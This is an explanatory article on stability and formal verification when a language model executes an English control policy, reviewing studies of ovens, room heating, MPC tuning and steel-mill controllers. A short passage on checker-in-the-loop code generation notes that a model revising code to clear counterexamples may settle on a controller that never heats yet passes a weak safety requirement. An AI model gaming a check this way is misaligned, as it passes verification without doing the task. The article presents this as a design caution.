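# Stability and formal verification when a language model executes a written control policy

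## Feedback control and a policy written in English

Feedback control means steering a physical process by measuring its behaviour and adjusting its input in response. A household thermostat, for example, reads the room temperature, compares it with a set point and turns the heating up or down. Engineers usually write the rule that connects reading to command as an equation or a few lines of code. In the last few years, researchers have also tried writing the rule in ordinary English and having a large language model apply it, one reading at a time, to a heater, a robot or a process plant.

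Two older disciplines can help us judge whether to trust a language model to execute a written control policy. Control theory studies whether a process under feedback settles down or runs out of control. Formal verification, a branch of computer science, studies how to prove that a system meets a precisely stated requirement, whereas testing only checks it on examples. Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues (2026), in *When control meets large language models*, trace the study of feedback to Norbert Wiener's cybernetics of 1948 and date the rapid convergence of control theory and language models from 2023 onward. They call the joint field "fragmented", so anyone who wants a guarantee today has to build it from work that the two disciplines did separately.

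### The parts of the loop

Keeping an oven near 150 °C involves all the parts of a feedback loop. The oven is the *plant*, the physical process under control. A thermometer is the *sensor*. The *controller* takes the reading and produces a *command*, here 1 for heater on and 0 for heater off. *Sampling steps* occur at fixed intervals and are numbered $k$. At each step, the controller gets one reading and issues one command, which the heater holds until step $k+1$.

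Here is an oven simple enough to compute by hand:

$$T(k+1) = 0.99\,T(k) + 2\,u(k), \qquad u(k) \in \{0,1\}$$

$T(k)$ is the temperature in °C and $u(k)$ is the command. Over one step the oven keeps 99% of its temperature and gains 2 degrees if the heater is on. Setting $T(k+1) = T(k)$ gives $T = 200u$, so the oven settles at 0 °C with the heater off and at 200 °C with it on. A real oven cools to room temperature, but we take the surroundings as 0 °C to simplify the arithmetic. The coefficients 0.99 and 2 are round numbers chosen for illustration.

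The control rule has two thresholds and a memory:

$$u(k) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } T(k) \le 140 \\ 0 & \text{if } T(k) \ge 160 \\ u(k-1) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Engineers call this a relay with hysteresis. Between the thresholds the heater stays in its current setting, on or off, which prevents it from switching rapidly around a single set point. With the numbers above, the oven settles into a repeating cycle of 56 steps, 42 with the heater on and 14 with it off. Temperature alone does not determine what happens next, because at 150 °C the oven may be heating up or cooling down. The *state* of the loop therefore consists of both the temperature and the last command.

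*Physical AI* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) distinguishes several sources of error in loops like this one. A disturbance acts on the plant from outside, as when someone opens the oven door. Measurement noise affects the reading but not the oven itself. Model uncertainty is the mismatch between the equation and the real oven. These can look much the same on a temperature chart, but they need different remedies. The team also warns that feedback does not guarantee stability, because a correction in the right direction can still destabilize a loop if it arrives late enough. Delay matters here because a language model may need seconds to produce a command that a coded relay produces almost at once.

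Suppose an engineer types the rule into a model's prompt: turn the heater on at or below 140 °C, turn it off at or above 160 °C, otherwise keep the last action. That sentence is the *written policy*. Its formal counterpart, the three-line equation above, is the *reference rule*. The *executed policy* consists of the commands that the model, its prompt and the program that reads its output together produce for each input. A coded relay follows the reference rule exactly unless it has a bug, but a language model may not, and much of the difficulty of the subject comes from this gap. A theorem about the reference rule applies to the oven only if the executed policy matches the rule closely enough.

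### Stability, safety and liveness

A *requirement* states what the whole loop must achieve or avoid. "Stable" has a narrower meaning than "well behaved", though people often use it that way. An oven can be stable and still ruin what is inside it.

*Stability* concerns what happens after a disturbance. The textbook chapter *Stability* illustrates it with a car under cruise control at 50 mph. The 50 mph operating point is an equilibrium, a condition that the system does not leave on its own, and the expectation is that the car will eventually return to that speed after something displaces it. The standard tool for proving this is a *Lyapunov function*, which Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese, in *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control*, introduce alongside the various notions of stability, both for systems that change continuously and for systems that, like the sampled oven, change in steps. A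 Lyapunov function $V$ assigns a number to every state, rather like an energy. It is zero at the equilibrium $x^*$, positive everywhere else, and it falls at every step:

$$V(f(x)) - V(x) < 0 \quad \text{for every } x \neq x^*$$

where $f(x)$ is the state that follows $x$. Under mild conditions on $V$ and $f$, this is enough to show that the state closes in on the equilibrium, and the engineer never has to compute a single trajectory.

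If the heater in the example oven jams on, the equilibrium is 200 °C. $V(T) = (T-200)^2$ is a Lyapunov function because each step multiplies the distance to 200 °C by 0.99, and so multiplies $V$ by 0.9801. The broken oven therefore meets the textbook definition of stability, even though its equilibrium is 40 degrees above the switch-off threshold.

The working oven, meanwhile, has no equilibrium at all. The relay never lets the temperature rest, because the heater goes off long before 200 °C and comes back on long before 0 °C. A proof that the temperature returns to one particular value is therefore out of reach, and the useful claim is about a region. An *invariant set* is a set $S$ of states that the loop never leaves once it has entered:

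$$x(k) \in S \;\Rightarrow\; x(k+1) \in S$$

Lyapunov functions supply invariant sets, since the states where $V$ lies below some fixed level form one. But the example oven has an invariant set that doesn't depend on the controller. If the temperature is between 0 and 200 °C now, it will be between 0 and 200 °C at the next step whatever the command, even if the language model outputs zeros and ones at random. This bound is nearly worthless, because 200 °C is far too hot. The value of a proof that a language-model controller keeps its system bounded depends on how large the bounding set is and whether the controller contributes to the bound.

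A *safety* requirement is that something bad never happens, such as the oven exceeding 165 °C. A *liveness* requirement is that something good eventually happens, such as the oven reaching 140 °C. A single reading of 166 °C refutes the safety requirement, but no finite record can refute the liveness requirement, because an oven that has been cold for a thousand steps might still warm up on the next one. Either requirement is trivial to meet alone. If the oven starts cold, leaving the heater off forever keeps it from exceeding 165 °C, and leaving the heater on forever brings it to 140 °C.

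The requirement for the example oven therefore has a part of each kind. The oven must enter the band from 140 to 160 °C, and from then on it must stay within 135 to 165 °C. The outer band is wider because a sampled controller always reacts a little late. If the oven is at 159.9 °C with the heater on, the controller leaves the heater on, and one step later the oven is at 160.3 °C. If the oven is at 140.1 °C with the heater off, the heater stays off and the oven cools to 138.7 °C. Even a perfectly coded relay would fail a requirement to stay within exactly 140 to 160 °C.

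### Stating a requirement and checking it

English is loose about time, so verification engineers write requirements in a *temporal logic*, a formal language with operators for when things hold. Three operators cover most of what an oven needs. "Always $p$" means that $p$ holds now and at every later step. "Eventually $p$" means that $p$ holds now or at some later step. "Within $n$ steps $p$" means that $p$ holds now or at one of the next $n$ steps. Write $B$ for "the temperature is between 140 and 160 °C" and $W$ for "the temperature is between 135 and 165 °C". The requirement becomes:

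$$\text{eventually } B \quad \text{and} \quad \text{always}\,(B \Rightarrow \text{always } W)$$

The liveness part comes first and the safety part second. The slightly different formula "eventually ($B$ and always $W$)" also accepts an oven that reaches 150 °C, shoots up to 190 °C, and keeps $W$ true only after it comes back. Most people who wrote "enter the band and then stay" would not want that oven, even though the formula looks like an equally good translation.

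The "within" operator adds a deadline to an "eventually" requirement. If the example oven starts at 20 °C with the heater on, it first reads above 140 °C at step 110. An engineer could therefore replace "eventually $B$" with "within 110 steps $B$" for starts at 20 °C or above but below the band. The new version is a safety requirement, because if the oven is still below the band at step 110, the record up to that point is enough to show a violation.

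*Model checking* automatically examines every reachable state of a formal model. The engineer gives the checker descriptions of the plant and the controller, the possible starting states and the requirement. For a simple safety requirement, the checker works out all possible successors of the starting states, then the successors of those, until it finds a forbidden state or runs out of new states. A continuous temperature has infinitely many values, so a basic checker needs a coarser version of the oven. Rounding to a tenth of a degree between 0 and 200 °C gives 2,001 temperatures, and two possible last commands double that to 4,002 states. The rounding takes some care because each rounded state must represent every temperature it covers. When the requirement fails, the checker returns a *counterexample*, a concrete sequence of states that breaks it. If someone mistypes the upper threshold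 as 170 °C, the counterexample from a starting temperature of 140 °C is 54 steps of uninterrupted heating that end at 165.1 °C. This sequence shows the engineer where to look for the mistake. The proof covers only what the engineer put into the model, so if the relay equation stood in for the language model, the result applies to the equation and not to the language model itself.

*Runtime monitoring* checks the real system as it runs instead of searching exhaustively. A *runtime monitor* is a small program that receives the readings and commands as they occur and tracks whether the requirement still holds. For the safety part of the oven's requirement, it needs one bit of memory to record whether the temperature has entered the inner band. Once that bit is set, any reading outside 135 to 165 °C is a violation. For a deadline, the monitor needs a step counter. For an "eventually" with no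 deadline, it can confirm success but can never report failure, which is the practical reason for preferring deadlines. A monitor checks the commands the language model actually produced, which model checking of the relay equation does not. But it covers only one run, and a monitor for the 165 °C limit reports the violation only after the oven is too hot.

### An English rule in charge of an oven

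*Natural-Language Relay Control for a SISO Thermal Plant* (Rojas-Ordoñez, Segura and colleagues, *Applied Sciences*, December 2025) reports a small experiment with the same relay rule. A local language model ran a simulated oven from an English policy, and the experiment compared it with the same policy in code. SISO means single input, single output, which here are one temperature reading and one heater. The simulated oven's equation has the same form as the example oven's but its own coefficients. Its target of 150 °C with a tolerance of 10 °C gives the same thresholds of 140 and 160 °C.

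The prompt has two parts. A standing instruction states the relay rule in plain English, with numbers where an operator might say "too hot" or "too cold". At each step, the program around the model adds a short template containing the temperature and the previous command, which supplies the memory that the rule needs. The temperature is the last available reading, one step old, and the coded relay has the same delay to keep the comparison fair.

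The model ran on a desktop-class computer through Ollama, which serves models locally. It used greedy decoding, which always outputs the most probable next token (a word or word fragment), and its output was limited to one token. Greedy decoding removes deliberate randomness but does not guarantee that the same prompt always produces the same token in practice. A *schema check* then accepted the output only if it was the single character 0 or 1. If the check failed, the control program resent the same prompt, up to a small number of times (the paper recommends two or three). If every attempt failed, the coded relay supplied the command for that step.

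The check covers only the output's format, so a 1 at 170 °C would pass. If greedy decoding is deterministic, as the paper states, then resending an identical prompt will return the same invalid token. Retries can help only to the extent that the output varies between identical calls.

In the main run, the model agreed with the coded relay on 100% of steps. Both controllers switched the heater 20 times, and the schema check rejected nothing. With artificial sensor noise, the count rose to 21 switches. The 20-degree gap between the thresholds, which the coded relay also has, filters out the noise, although the paper credits the language policy.

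The next version of the prompt removed the memory, leaving only the instruction to turn the heater on below 150 °C and off at or above 150 °C. The number of switches rose from 20 to 58. So the "keep the last action" clause had been reducing the switching, and the model followed it only when it was in the prompt. This is probably the part of the experiment that reveals most about the model, since it shows the behaviour of the loop changing as expected with the text of the prompt.

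The paper is not entirely consistent about the 100% figure. The discussion says that the language policy matched the relay on "most steps", and another passage describes a few mismatches at steps where the fallback took over, although the results list no such steps. Mismatches there would also be puzzling because the fallback is the coded relay, so its commands would match by construction. The most likely explanation is that some text survived from an earlier version of the experiment. The 100% may well be right for the run it describes, but it covers only one run, and the paper lists multi-run statistics as future work.

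Percentage agreement can also overstate how well a controller follows this kind of rule, because on most steps the correct command is the same as the previous one. The example oven switches twice in each 56-step cycle, so a controller that just copied the previous command from a log of the coded relay would agree with the relay on 54 of 56 steps, or about 96%. If that controller ran the heater itself, it would never switch it off, and the oven would climb to 200 °C. The most informative steps in the published run are the 20 or so where the command had to change and those with readings just short of a threshold. The model got all of them right, which is decent evidence, but they are a much smaller sample than the full run.

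In the paper's simulation, the oven was in the 140 to 160 °C band for 70% of the steps with the memory rule and 92% without it. Both versions keep the heater on until the oven first reaches 140 °C, so if the two runs began at the same temperature and lasted equally long, the warm-up can account for at most 8% of the steps. With the memory rule, the oven was therefore outside the band for at least 22% of the steps after first reaching it. The likely cause seems to be overshoot at the thresholds, made worse by the stale reading. The coded relay would have done the same with the same delay, so this is not evidence against the language model. But it does not fit well with the paper's statement that the oven stays within the band indefinitely, and it shows why a requirement needs its own limits, separate from the thresholds in the rule.

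Rojas-Ordoñez and colleagues acknowledge that they used no physical oven and that the language model adds no formal stability guarantee beyond the relay's. They leave runtime monitors and model checking of the English policy to future work. They also restrict the approach to slow processes because a model's response time varies.

The paper's case for using English is that people who cannot program could adjust the controller, for instance by telling it to be "less sensitive". None of its four scenarios includes such an instruction, which would conflict with the paper's own method of removing ambiguity by replacing vague words with numbers. If an operator edits the thresholds in the English text, the coded fallback also keeps the old ones unless someone updates the code.

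### A harder rule gives lower agreement

A model that follows a two-threshold rule perfectly may not do the same with a longer one. In *Closed-Loop Control with Rule-Aligned Small Language Models and Multi-Agent Self-Correction*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) simulated the heating and cooling of a room with five possible commands: strong heating, normal heating, strong cooling, normal cooling and no action. Their rule applies the strong commands if the temperature is outside the safety limits, and otherwise the normal commands if it is outside the target band. Within the band, a memory clause continues heating or cooling if the previous command was already doing so. At each step, a program compares the model's command with the coded rule's. If they differ, a second model writes a hint and the first tries again.

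Even with those hints, an untrained model with 1.5 billion parameters matched the coded rule only 39.5% of the time over 2,000 samples. After training on this rule, it reached 91.5% over 15,000 steps, with individual test cases between 86.3% and 100%. On a separate set of 1,500 samples, GPT-4o scored 93.07%, DeepSeek-V3 98.47% and the trained small model 96.67%. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 date from 2024, so their scores don't show what current large models can do. Still, these results make it hard to generalize the oven study's 100% to other language models and written rules. The room rule has more branches and commands than the oven rule, and the test conditions varied more, with starting temperatures from 0 to 45 °C and set points from 0 to 40 °C. No experiment has separated these differences, so it is unclear which matters most.

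Wang and colleagues also report that room temperatures under their trained model were nearly identical to those under the coded rule, and they conclude that the system can obtain long-term stability. In the algorithm they print, however, the heater always receives the command that the coded rule prescribes. The model's command is used only if it equals the rule's, and if the two still differ after the last retry, the rule's command is used instead. A model that emitted nonsense at every step would therefore produce the same temperatures, apart from the delay. In a loop of that design, the stability comes from the coded rule, and the model contributes almost nothing to controlling the room. The program they ran may differ from the printed algorithm, though, since their plots show GPT-4o's temperatures fluctuating irregularly.

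## Choosing what the language model may decide

In the room-heating loop of Wang and colleagues, the coded rule set every final command, so neither the model's mistakes nor its good decisions could affect the heater. Most designs give the model more authority, and the kind of authority largely determines what an engineer has to prove.

There are four common roles. In *direct control*, the model issues every command, as it did in the oven study. In *selection*, it chooses among controllers that engineers have already built. In *tuning*, a conventional controller issues the commands and the model adjusts its set-points, limits or cost weights. In *authorship*, the model writes the controller's code before operation and plays no part afterwards. For the example oven, the roles compare like this:

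| Role | What the model outputs | When an error reaches the oven | What the engineer must still prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct control | 0 or 1 at every step | At that same step | The executed policy meets the requirement for every input and every delay |
| Selection | The name of a coded relay | At the next step, until the next choice | Each relay meets the requirement, and so does switching among them |
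| Tuning | New thresholds for one coded relay | When the temperature reaches the wrong threshold | The relay meets the requirement for every threshold the program accepts |
| Authorship | The relay's code | After release, whenever the faulty line runs | The code meets the requirement, as for any other program |

### Issuing every command

Direct control is attractive because the English text is the whole controller. Editing the prompt changes the behaviour, and the model can give a reason with each command. *Autonomous Industrial Control using an Agentic Framework with Large Language Models* (2024) describes an early version, in which several prompted models switched a real heater on and off according to written thresholds. The heater was part of the Temperature Control Lab, a small Arduino-based kit used in several of these experiments.

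Østensen, Mino Calero and colleagues (2026) set a harder task than switching a relay. Their plant was a box of 50 by 50 by 60 cm with a heater of adjustable power and a fan that is either on or off. Every 60 seconds for about six hours, a model received the inside temperature, the outside temperature and a changing set-point, and returned both commands with a short explanation. Mistral 7B, GPT-4o and Qwen-3 14B kept the average error below 1 °C, and Qwen-3 14B had the lowest at 0.086 °C. The other two models, Gemma-3 1B and Phi-4 Mini, left the box several degrees too cold for most of the run.

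The 0.086 °C figure probably makes the model look better than it is. The temperatures came from a simulation, and the equation in the paper assumes that no heat escapes through the walls. If the simulation used that equation, the box holds its temperature whenever the heater and fan are off, which makes accurate tracking much easier than in a real enclosure.

The small models confused the effects of the heater and the fan, although the prompt stated plainly which device heats and which one cools. With the box at 23.6 °C and the set-point at 26.8 °C, Gemma turned the heater off and the fan on, explaining that the fan would raise the temperature. With the box 5 degrees above the set-point, Phi-4 Mini ran the heater at full power to cool it. Both outputs would have passed a schema check because they had the right format.

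Errors like these matter more than equally frequent random errors, because the model tends to repeat them whenever the situation recurs. In the example oven, the temperature is at most 160.4 °C when it first reads 160 or above, and from there it takes 13 wrong "on" commands in a row to exceed 165 °C. The first reading at or below 140 can be as low as 138.6 °C, and from there three wrong "off" commands in a row take the oven below 135 °C. A model that errs at random on 1% of steps would make three particular errors in a row about once in a million tries, but one that has the lower threshold backwards would make them the first time the oven cooled to that threshold.

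Østensen and colleagues also asked the models to use one of the two devices as little as possible. When the prompt restricted the heater, Mistral's average error rose to 6.5 °C, the highest of the five models, because it almost stopped heating and tried to regulate the temperature with the fan. The researchers interpret this as an inability to balance competing aims. But their prompt ranked minimal heater use above accuracy, so leaving the heater off arguably followed the instructions more closely. Qwen and GPT-4o, which kept the error below 0.2 °C, followed the experimenters' intent rather than their written priorities. Someone must decide what such a prompt means before anyone can prove that the executed policy matches it.

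*Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2025) compares direct control with PID control, the standard industrial method. A PID controller computes its command as a weighted sum of the current error, the accumulated past error and the error's rate of change, using fixed weights called gains. The experiment used two of the laboratory kits, with a fan pointed at one heater. The task was to hold the average temperature of the two heaters at a set-point. Other prompted models checked each proposal and sent it back if it moved the average the wrong way or exceeded the power limit.

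On the physical kits, the time-weighted average error was 0.76 degrees with PID and 1.03 with GPT-3.5. On a simulated copy, it was 0.21 with PID, 0.62 with GPT-3.5, 0.82 with GPT-4o, and 1.88 and 2.12 with two small Llama models. The abstract calls the performance similar to PID's, which is fair for the hardware run but generous for the simulation, where the best language model's error was about three times PID's.

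Slow answers also disrupted the control loop in the hardware run, where a decision took 34 seconds on average and up to 73. In the meantime the heaters kept running on the previous command, so the readings no longer matched what the checking models predicted, which led to more retries and longer waits. The simulated plant paused while the language model decided, so its error figures leave out most of the effect of these delays.

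The models also made some poor physical predictions. In one comparison, the true temperature rose by about 0.5 degrees between the 3rd and the 30th second, while the model predicted a rise of 3.7. Østensen and colleagues avoided relying on such predictions by letting Qwen and GPT-4o test ten minutes of commands in a simulator before committing to them. They report smoother control and less use of the heater and fan. The simulator improves the proposals, but the model still decides which one to send, so any proof about the system must still account for the model's choices.

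### Choosing among ready-made controllers

In selection, the model chooses among controllers that someone designed and tested, and every command comes from one of them. The worst the model can do is pick the wrong one for the moment. In *Large Language Model Guided Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump Control*, Demirel, Fernengel and colleagues built a supervisor of this type for a simulated house. The supervisor chose among four neural-network controllers that had learned by trial and error to balance comfort against electricity cost. The most successful controller is called PPO, after its training method.

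Every five minutes, each controller proposed an action and the program calculated the reward that the action would earn over the next step. The language model received the proposals, their rewards, and forecasts of prices and set-points. In *guided* mode it picked one controller. In *weighted* mode it picked two and averaged their actions using weights it chose. If the output was still invalid after one retry, PPO took over for that step.

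Over ten simulated days, PPO alone earned a mean reward of 221.4. GPT-4.1 earned 232.7 in guided mode, 5.1% more, and 228.9 in weighted mode. The guided-mode advantage held when Demirel and colleagues compared the two under the same random conditions (a mean difference of 11.4, with a 95% interval from 5.4 to 18.4). Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B did worse than PPO in both modes, so a supervisor can also make a good controller perform worse. A decision took 1 to 3.3 seconds, compared with 14 milliseconds for a learned controller alone, but the delay hardly matters at five-minute intervals.

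Demirel and colleagues do not report the score of a rule that always picks the proposal with the highest next-step reward. The prompt already contains these rewards, so the rule would take one line of code. Without that score, the 5.1% could come from GPT-4.1's use of the forecasts or from copying the largest number, and only the use of forecasts would justify having a language model make the choice.

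Output in a valid format may still be unusable. At some moderate sampling settings, Llama's weighted output was always valid JSON (a standard text format for structured data), yet PPO still had to take over on 7 to 8% of steps. Presumably the weights broke another of the prompt's rules, such as the requirement that they add up to 1.

Selection leaves less to prove than direct control, because the engineer can examine each controller in isolation. But proofs about the individual controllers do not automatically cover the combination. Switching too quickly between two stable controllers can destabilize a plant, so such designs may need a minimum time between switches, called a dwell time. Averaging two safe commands can also produce an unsafe one. For example, if one controller steers a robot left around an obstacle and another steers it right, the average drives it into the obstacle. The average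 is sure to be safe only if every command between the two is also safe, which is often true of heating power but often not of steering.

### Adjusting a conventional controller

*Model predictive control* (MPC) uses an equation of the plant to predict the effect of possible commands over the next stretch of time, then sends the commands with the lowest total penalty. It handles limits and several interacting inputs well, but its many penalty weights and time constants are hard for a non-specialist to set. *LLM-Enhanced Human-in-the-Loop MPC*, by Pershing, Stone and colleagues, used a language model to set them. An operator typed a request, Gemma 3 (12 billion parameters) translated it into new settings, and the program applied them only if the operator approved. The intended application was pharmaceutical manufacturing, but the plant was again the laboratory kit with two heaters.

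Most requests had the intended effect. When the operator asked for one temperature to respond faster, the model cut that loop's time constant from 30 to 5 seconds, and the temperature rose quickly and overshot by about 3 °C. When the operator asked for no overshoot, the model doubled the time constants to 60 seconds, which removed the overshoot but slowed the response. The model also sent several commands that set parameters to the values they already had.

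The request most important for safety went less well. The operator asked for the first temperature to stay between 38 and 42 °C and for heater power to stay between 20 and 70%. The model set all four limits correctly, and heater power stayed within its range, but the temperature briefly rose above 42 °C. In this controller, a power limit is a hard constraint, whereas exceeding a temperature bound only adds a penalty, so the optimizer may allow a brief violation if avoiding it would incur a larger penalty. Human approval offered little protection, because an operator who sees an upper bound of 42 °C has no reason to reject it.

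In direct control, a wrong command lasts one step unless the model repeats it. When the model instead tunes a conventional controller, the controller keeps applying a wrong parameter until someone changes it back. The harm can also appear late, so an upper threshold of 170 °C in the example oven can go unnoticed for more than 50 steps.

In exchange, tuning allows a proof that does not depend on the model's judgement. Suppose the model may change the oven's thresholds at any step, but a small program accepts only a lower threshold between 136.4 and 160 °C and an upper one between 140 and 164.6 °C, with the lower below the upper. Under the coded relay, the heater is on only below the upper threshold, so heating can take the oven no higher than $0.99 \times 164.6 + 2 = 164.95$ °C. The heater is off only above the lower threshold, so cooling can take the oven no lower than $0.99 \times 136.4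 = 135.04$ °C. Once the oven is in the inner band, it therefore stays within 135 to 165 °C even if the model picks new thresholds at random on every step. The other two limits ensure that the oven reaches the inner band. Direct control has no equivalent, because the only values to restrict are 0 and 1 and the oven needs both.

### Writing the controller before operation

Under authorship, the language model writes the controller's code but takes no part in the running control loop. The plant runs ordinary code that is fast, gives the same output for the same input and does not change while engineers examine it. Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues (2026), in *From Language Models to Control Policies*, tried this on a simulation of hot steel rolling, in which a mill flattens a heated slab over as many as 25 passes. Before each pass, a controller chooses how much thickness to take off, how long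 to wait and how fast to roll. The slab must end up with the right thickness, temperature and grain size.

Gemini 2.5 Pro searches for a controller in repeated rounds. In each round, it proposes three strategies in English, picks one and writes it as a Python function. The program runs the function on eight rolling jobs and returns the total reward for each, with a breakdown that shows which factor, such as temperature or grain size, lost the most points. The model then makes a targeted change to the weakest part, or tries something quite different if progress has stalled. Siboni and colleagues ran this search 52 times, for a total of 730 rounds. In half of the runs, the best controller appeared by the fourth round.

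The best controller scored 55.5, compared with 41.0 for a simple hand-written one. In 81 further test jobs, it exceeded the mill's force or torque limits 13 times, compared with 4 for the hand-written controller, because the reward penalized such passes but did not forbid them. Siboni and colleagues acknowledge that a better hand-written controller might narrow the gap in score.

A search produces many controllers that are good at different jobs, and simulating one takes well under a second, so Siboni and colleagues assembled a small portfolio. They started with the controller that had the best average, then kept adding whichever one most improved the result when the best member handles each job. For a new job, the program simulates every member and uses the one that scores highest. Four controllers from the best run achieved 90% of the improvement that all 18 together achieved over the best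 single controller. When Siboni and colleagues chose the portfolio on half of the jobs and tested it on the other half, it scored 64.7, against 60.6 for the best single controller. The method relies entirely on the simulator, so it could choose the wrong controller for a job that the real mill handles differently.

The verification has five layers. A program inspects the structure of the code, then tracks the range of values each calculation can produce. A list of 11 specifications states what the function should and should not do. Z3, an automatic theorem prover, tries to prove them. The audit program translates the Python function into formulas and adds the statement that a specification fails, and Z3 searches for a permitted input that satisfies both the formulas and that statement. If no such input exists, the specification holds for every permitted input. Whatever Z3 cannot handle is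 tested on 207 inputs, most of them random.

For all 174 controllers in the audit, Z3 proved three safety specifications: never roll below the target thickness, never exceed the permitted reduction per pass, and never request a negative reduction. Z3 produced 45 proofs and 2 counterexamples for the specification that rolling speed should change in only one direction as force rises, and the remaining cases were tested instead. These are strong results, but they cover the controller's outputs and not the mill's response, which is how the best controller could pass the audit and still exceed the force and torque limits.

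It also got stuck on a job to roll a slab from 100 mm down to 2 mm. The thickness reached 5.400015 mm, which left 3.400015 mm to remove, just over the 3.4 mm limit for one pass. Because of the extra 0.000015 mm, the code skipped its finishing step and commanded a reduction of about 0.5 mm instead. The simulated mill treats any reduction under 1 mm as an empty pass, so the thickness stayed the same, and the controller repeated the command until the job ran out of passes. The best controller failed to finish 5 of 42 unusual jobs, compared with 2 for the simple hand-written one and 1 for a portfolio of four from the same pool.

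Checking the 11 specifications could not have caught this, because none of them required progress. Similarly, the oven that never switches on satisfies its upper limit. Siboni and colleagues point out that it would have been enough to add one line requiring the mill to take off at least 1 mm whenever at least 1 mm remains and the mill allows it.

The audit program had bugs too. An early version reported a proof for 63 controllers that the reduction varies sensibly with thickness, but the translator had replaced the reduction with a constant. Anyone who runs a prover on generated code would benefit from testing it on controllers they know to be wrong.

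### Putting the checker inside the writing process

Siboni and colleagues audited their controllers after the search, although a check takes a median of 0.05 seconds and could run during the search. Earlier work on programmable logic controllers (PLCs), the computers that run much factory equipment, used a verifier while generating programs. According to Vyas and Mercangöz, the LLM4PLC pipeline of Fakih and colleagues (2024) turned English descriptions into programs in the standard PLC languages and used feedback from a verifier to correct them.

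Suppose a model checker is the verifier for the example oven, and the language model mistakenly writes a relay with an upper threshold of 170 °C. The checker would return its counterexample, 54 steps of heating that end at 165.1 °C, and the program would add this sequence to the next prompt. The language model would then revise the code and the checker would test it again, until it found no violation or the attempts ran out. The program would release only code that passes the check, however unreliable the language model is.

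The requirement then becomes the weak point. If the checker tests only the 165 °C limit, a program that never turns the heater on will pass when the oven starts cold, and a model that keeps revising its code to remove counterexamples may well arrive at that program. The requirement therefore has to include reaching the inner band, preferably by a deadline. The checker's equation also has to be close enough to the real oven's behavior.

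Current models do not yet reliably write good controllers. In *Benchmarking and Reasoning Distillation of Large Language Models for Feedback Controller Design*, Zhou, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested six models on 132 simulated mechanical systems, such as masses joined by springs, with one to six moving parts. For each system, a model had three attempts at a PID-type controller and three at a sliding-mode controller, which pushes the system onto a chosen path along which the error shrinks toward zero. After each attempt, the model received a report of how the system had behaved.

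GPT-5.5 succeeded on 94.8% of the tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro on 90.4% and GLM-5.2 on 82.3%. Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded on 58.0%, DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 55.1% and Qwen3.5-397B on 50.0%, and all three fell below 40% on tasks with five or six moving parts. The models did better with sliding-mode control (80.6% on average) than with PID (63.0%), although human engineers usually find PID easier. Zhou and colleagues suggest that sliding-mode design follows a more explicit algebraic recipe, while tuning PID gains takes more trial and error than three attempts allow.

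Syntax errors and runaway systems accounted for a minority of the failures. On systems with four or more moving parts, almost all of Qwen's code ran and only 0.2% of its controllers diverged, but 68.3% settled too far from the target because their gains were too small. Qwen's median proportional gain was 8, compared with 78 for GPT-5.5, which also capped the output to restrain such an aggressive controller. The test is lenient about overshoot. A controller can pass after exceeding the target by up to 100%, so an oven set to 150 °C could reach 300 °C before settling. The success rates measure tracking in a five-second simulation, and a controller that passes still needs a proof of stability and safety.

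### If the rule can be coded, why keep the model?

The oven's rule takes three lines of code. They run almost instantly and cost nothing per step, and an engineer can verify them before the oven is switched on. A language model that applies the same rule adds delay and a new source of error, and can at best match the code. This objection to using a language model is correct for any rule that someone can write down completely and that nobody needs to change during operation.

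Operators sometimes need to change the rules, though, and many cannot program. Being able to edit the rules in English is therefore a good reason to use a language model for writing and tuning them, and the pharmaceutical experiment shows that a model can retune a predictive controller from a plain request. It is a weak reason to give the model direct control, because a model that handles a request every few hours doesn't need to answer every few seconds. The model can translate the new instruction into thresholds or code, a program can check the result, and the conventional controller can keep running.

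Unforeseen faults are a better reason to keep a language model connected during operation. In *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026), conventional controllers keep regulating the plant. After a fault detector reports a problem, language models reconfigure the controller using only admissible actions, and a simulation evaluates their proposals. *From Detection to Action* (2026) takes a similar approach. One model receives the fault and a map of the plant's operating states, then looks for a low-risk route back to a normal state. Another model turns that route into control actions.

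Vyas and Mercangöz tested how well models find such routes on 180 random state machines with 4 to 25 states. A checking step compared each proposed route with the machine's permitted transitions and returned any errors to the model, up to five times. GPT-4o's first route was valid in 80 to 100% of cases, depending on the size of the machine, and with corrections it always found a valid one. Even with corrections, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters found valid routes in only 30% of cases on the largest machines. If the map of states and transitions is complete, a textbook search algorithm finds the shortest route every time. A language model is worth using only when the map leaves out something important, such as a stuck valve recorded in a maintenance note. The random machines did not include such cases.

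So the reply to the objection holds when a decision depends on information that engineers could not encode in advance, the plant can safely wait for the answer, and something other than the model limits the damage if the answer is wrong. An oven can meet these conditions. Suppose an operator types that tonight's batch must stay below 155 °C. The coded relay cannot use that sentence, but a model can turn it into a new upper threshold. If the model chooses 155 °C, the range check accepts the number and the oven can reach 155.4 °C, because the relay reacts a step late. The threshold should be 154.5 °C or less. The range check still guarantees the 165 °C limit whatever threshold the model chooses, but the operator's limit is guaranteed only if that threshold is low enough.

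## Working out which stability claim holds

Some stability claims, such as the oven's 165 °C limit under the range check, hold for any output of the model. Others hold only if the model answers correctly, quickly, or both. Which claim an engineer can hope to prove depends largely on the plant and the model's role.

### When the plant settles by itself

The strongest claim assumes nothing about the model. It is available when the plant returns to rest by itself and the actuator has limited power. Suppose the plant follows $x(k+1) = a\,x(k) + b\,u(k)$, where $a$ is at least 0 and less than 1, $b$ is positive, and the command $u$ never exceeds $U$ in size. Applying the equation repeatedly gives:

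$$|x(k)| \le a^k |x(0)| + bU(1 + a + a^2 + \dots) = a^k|x(0)| + \frac{bU}{1-a}$$

The effect of the starting state fades, and what remains depends only on the strength of the actuator. For the example oven, $a = 0.99$, $b = 2$ and $U = 1$, so the last term is 200 °C. This is *input-to-state stability*, meaning a bounded disturbance causes only a bounded deviation. Here the disturbance is the model's commands, whether right or wrong.

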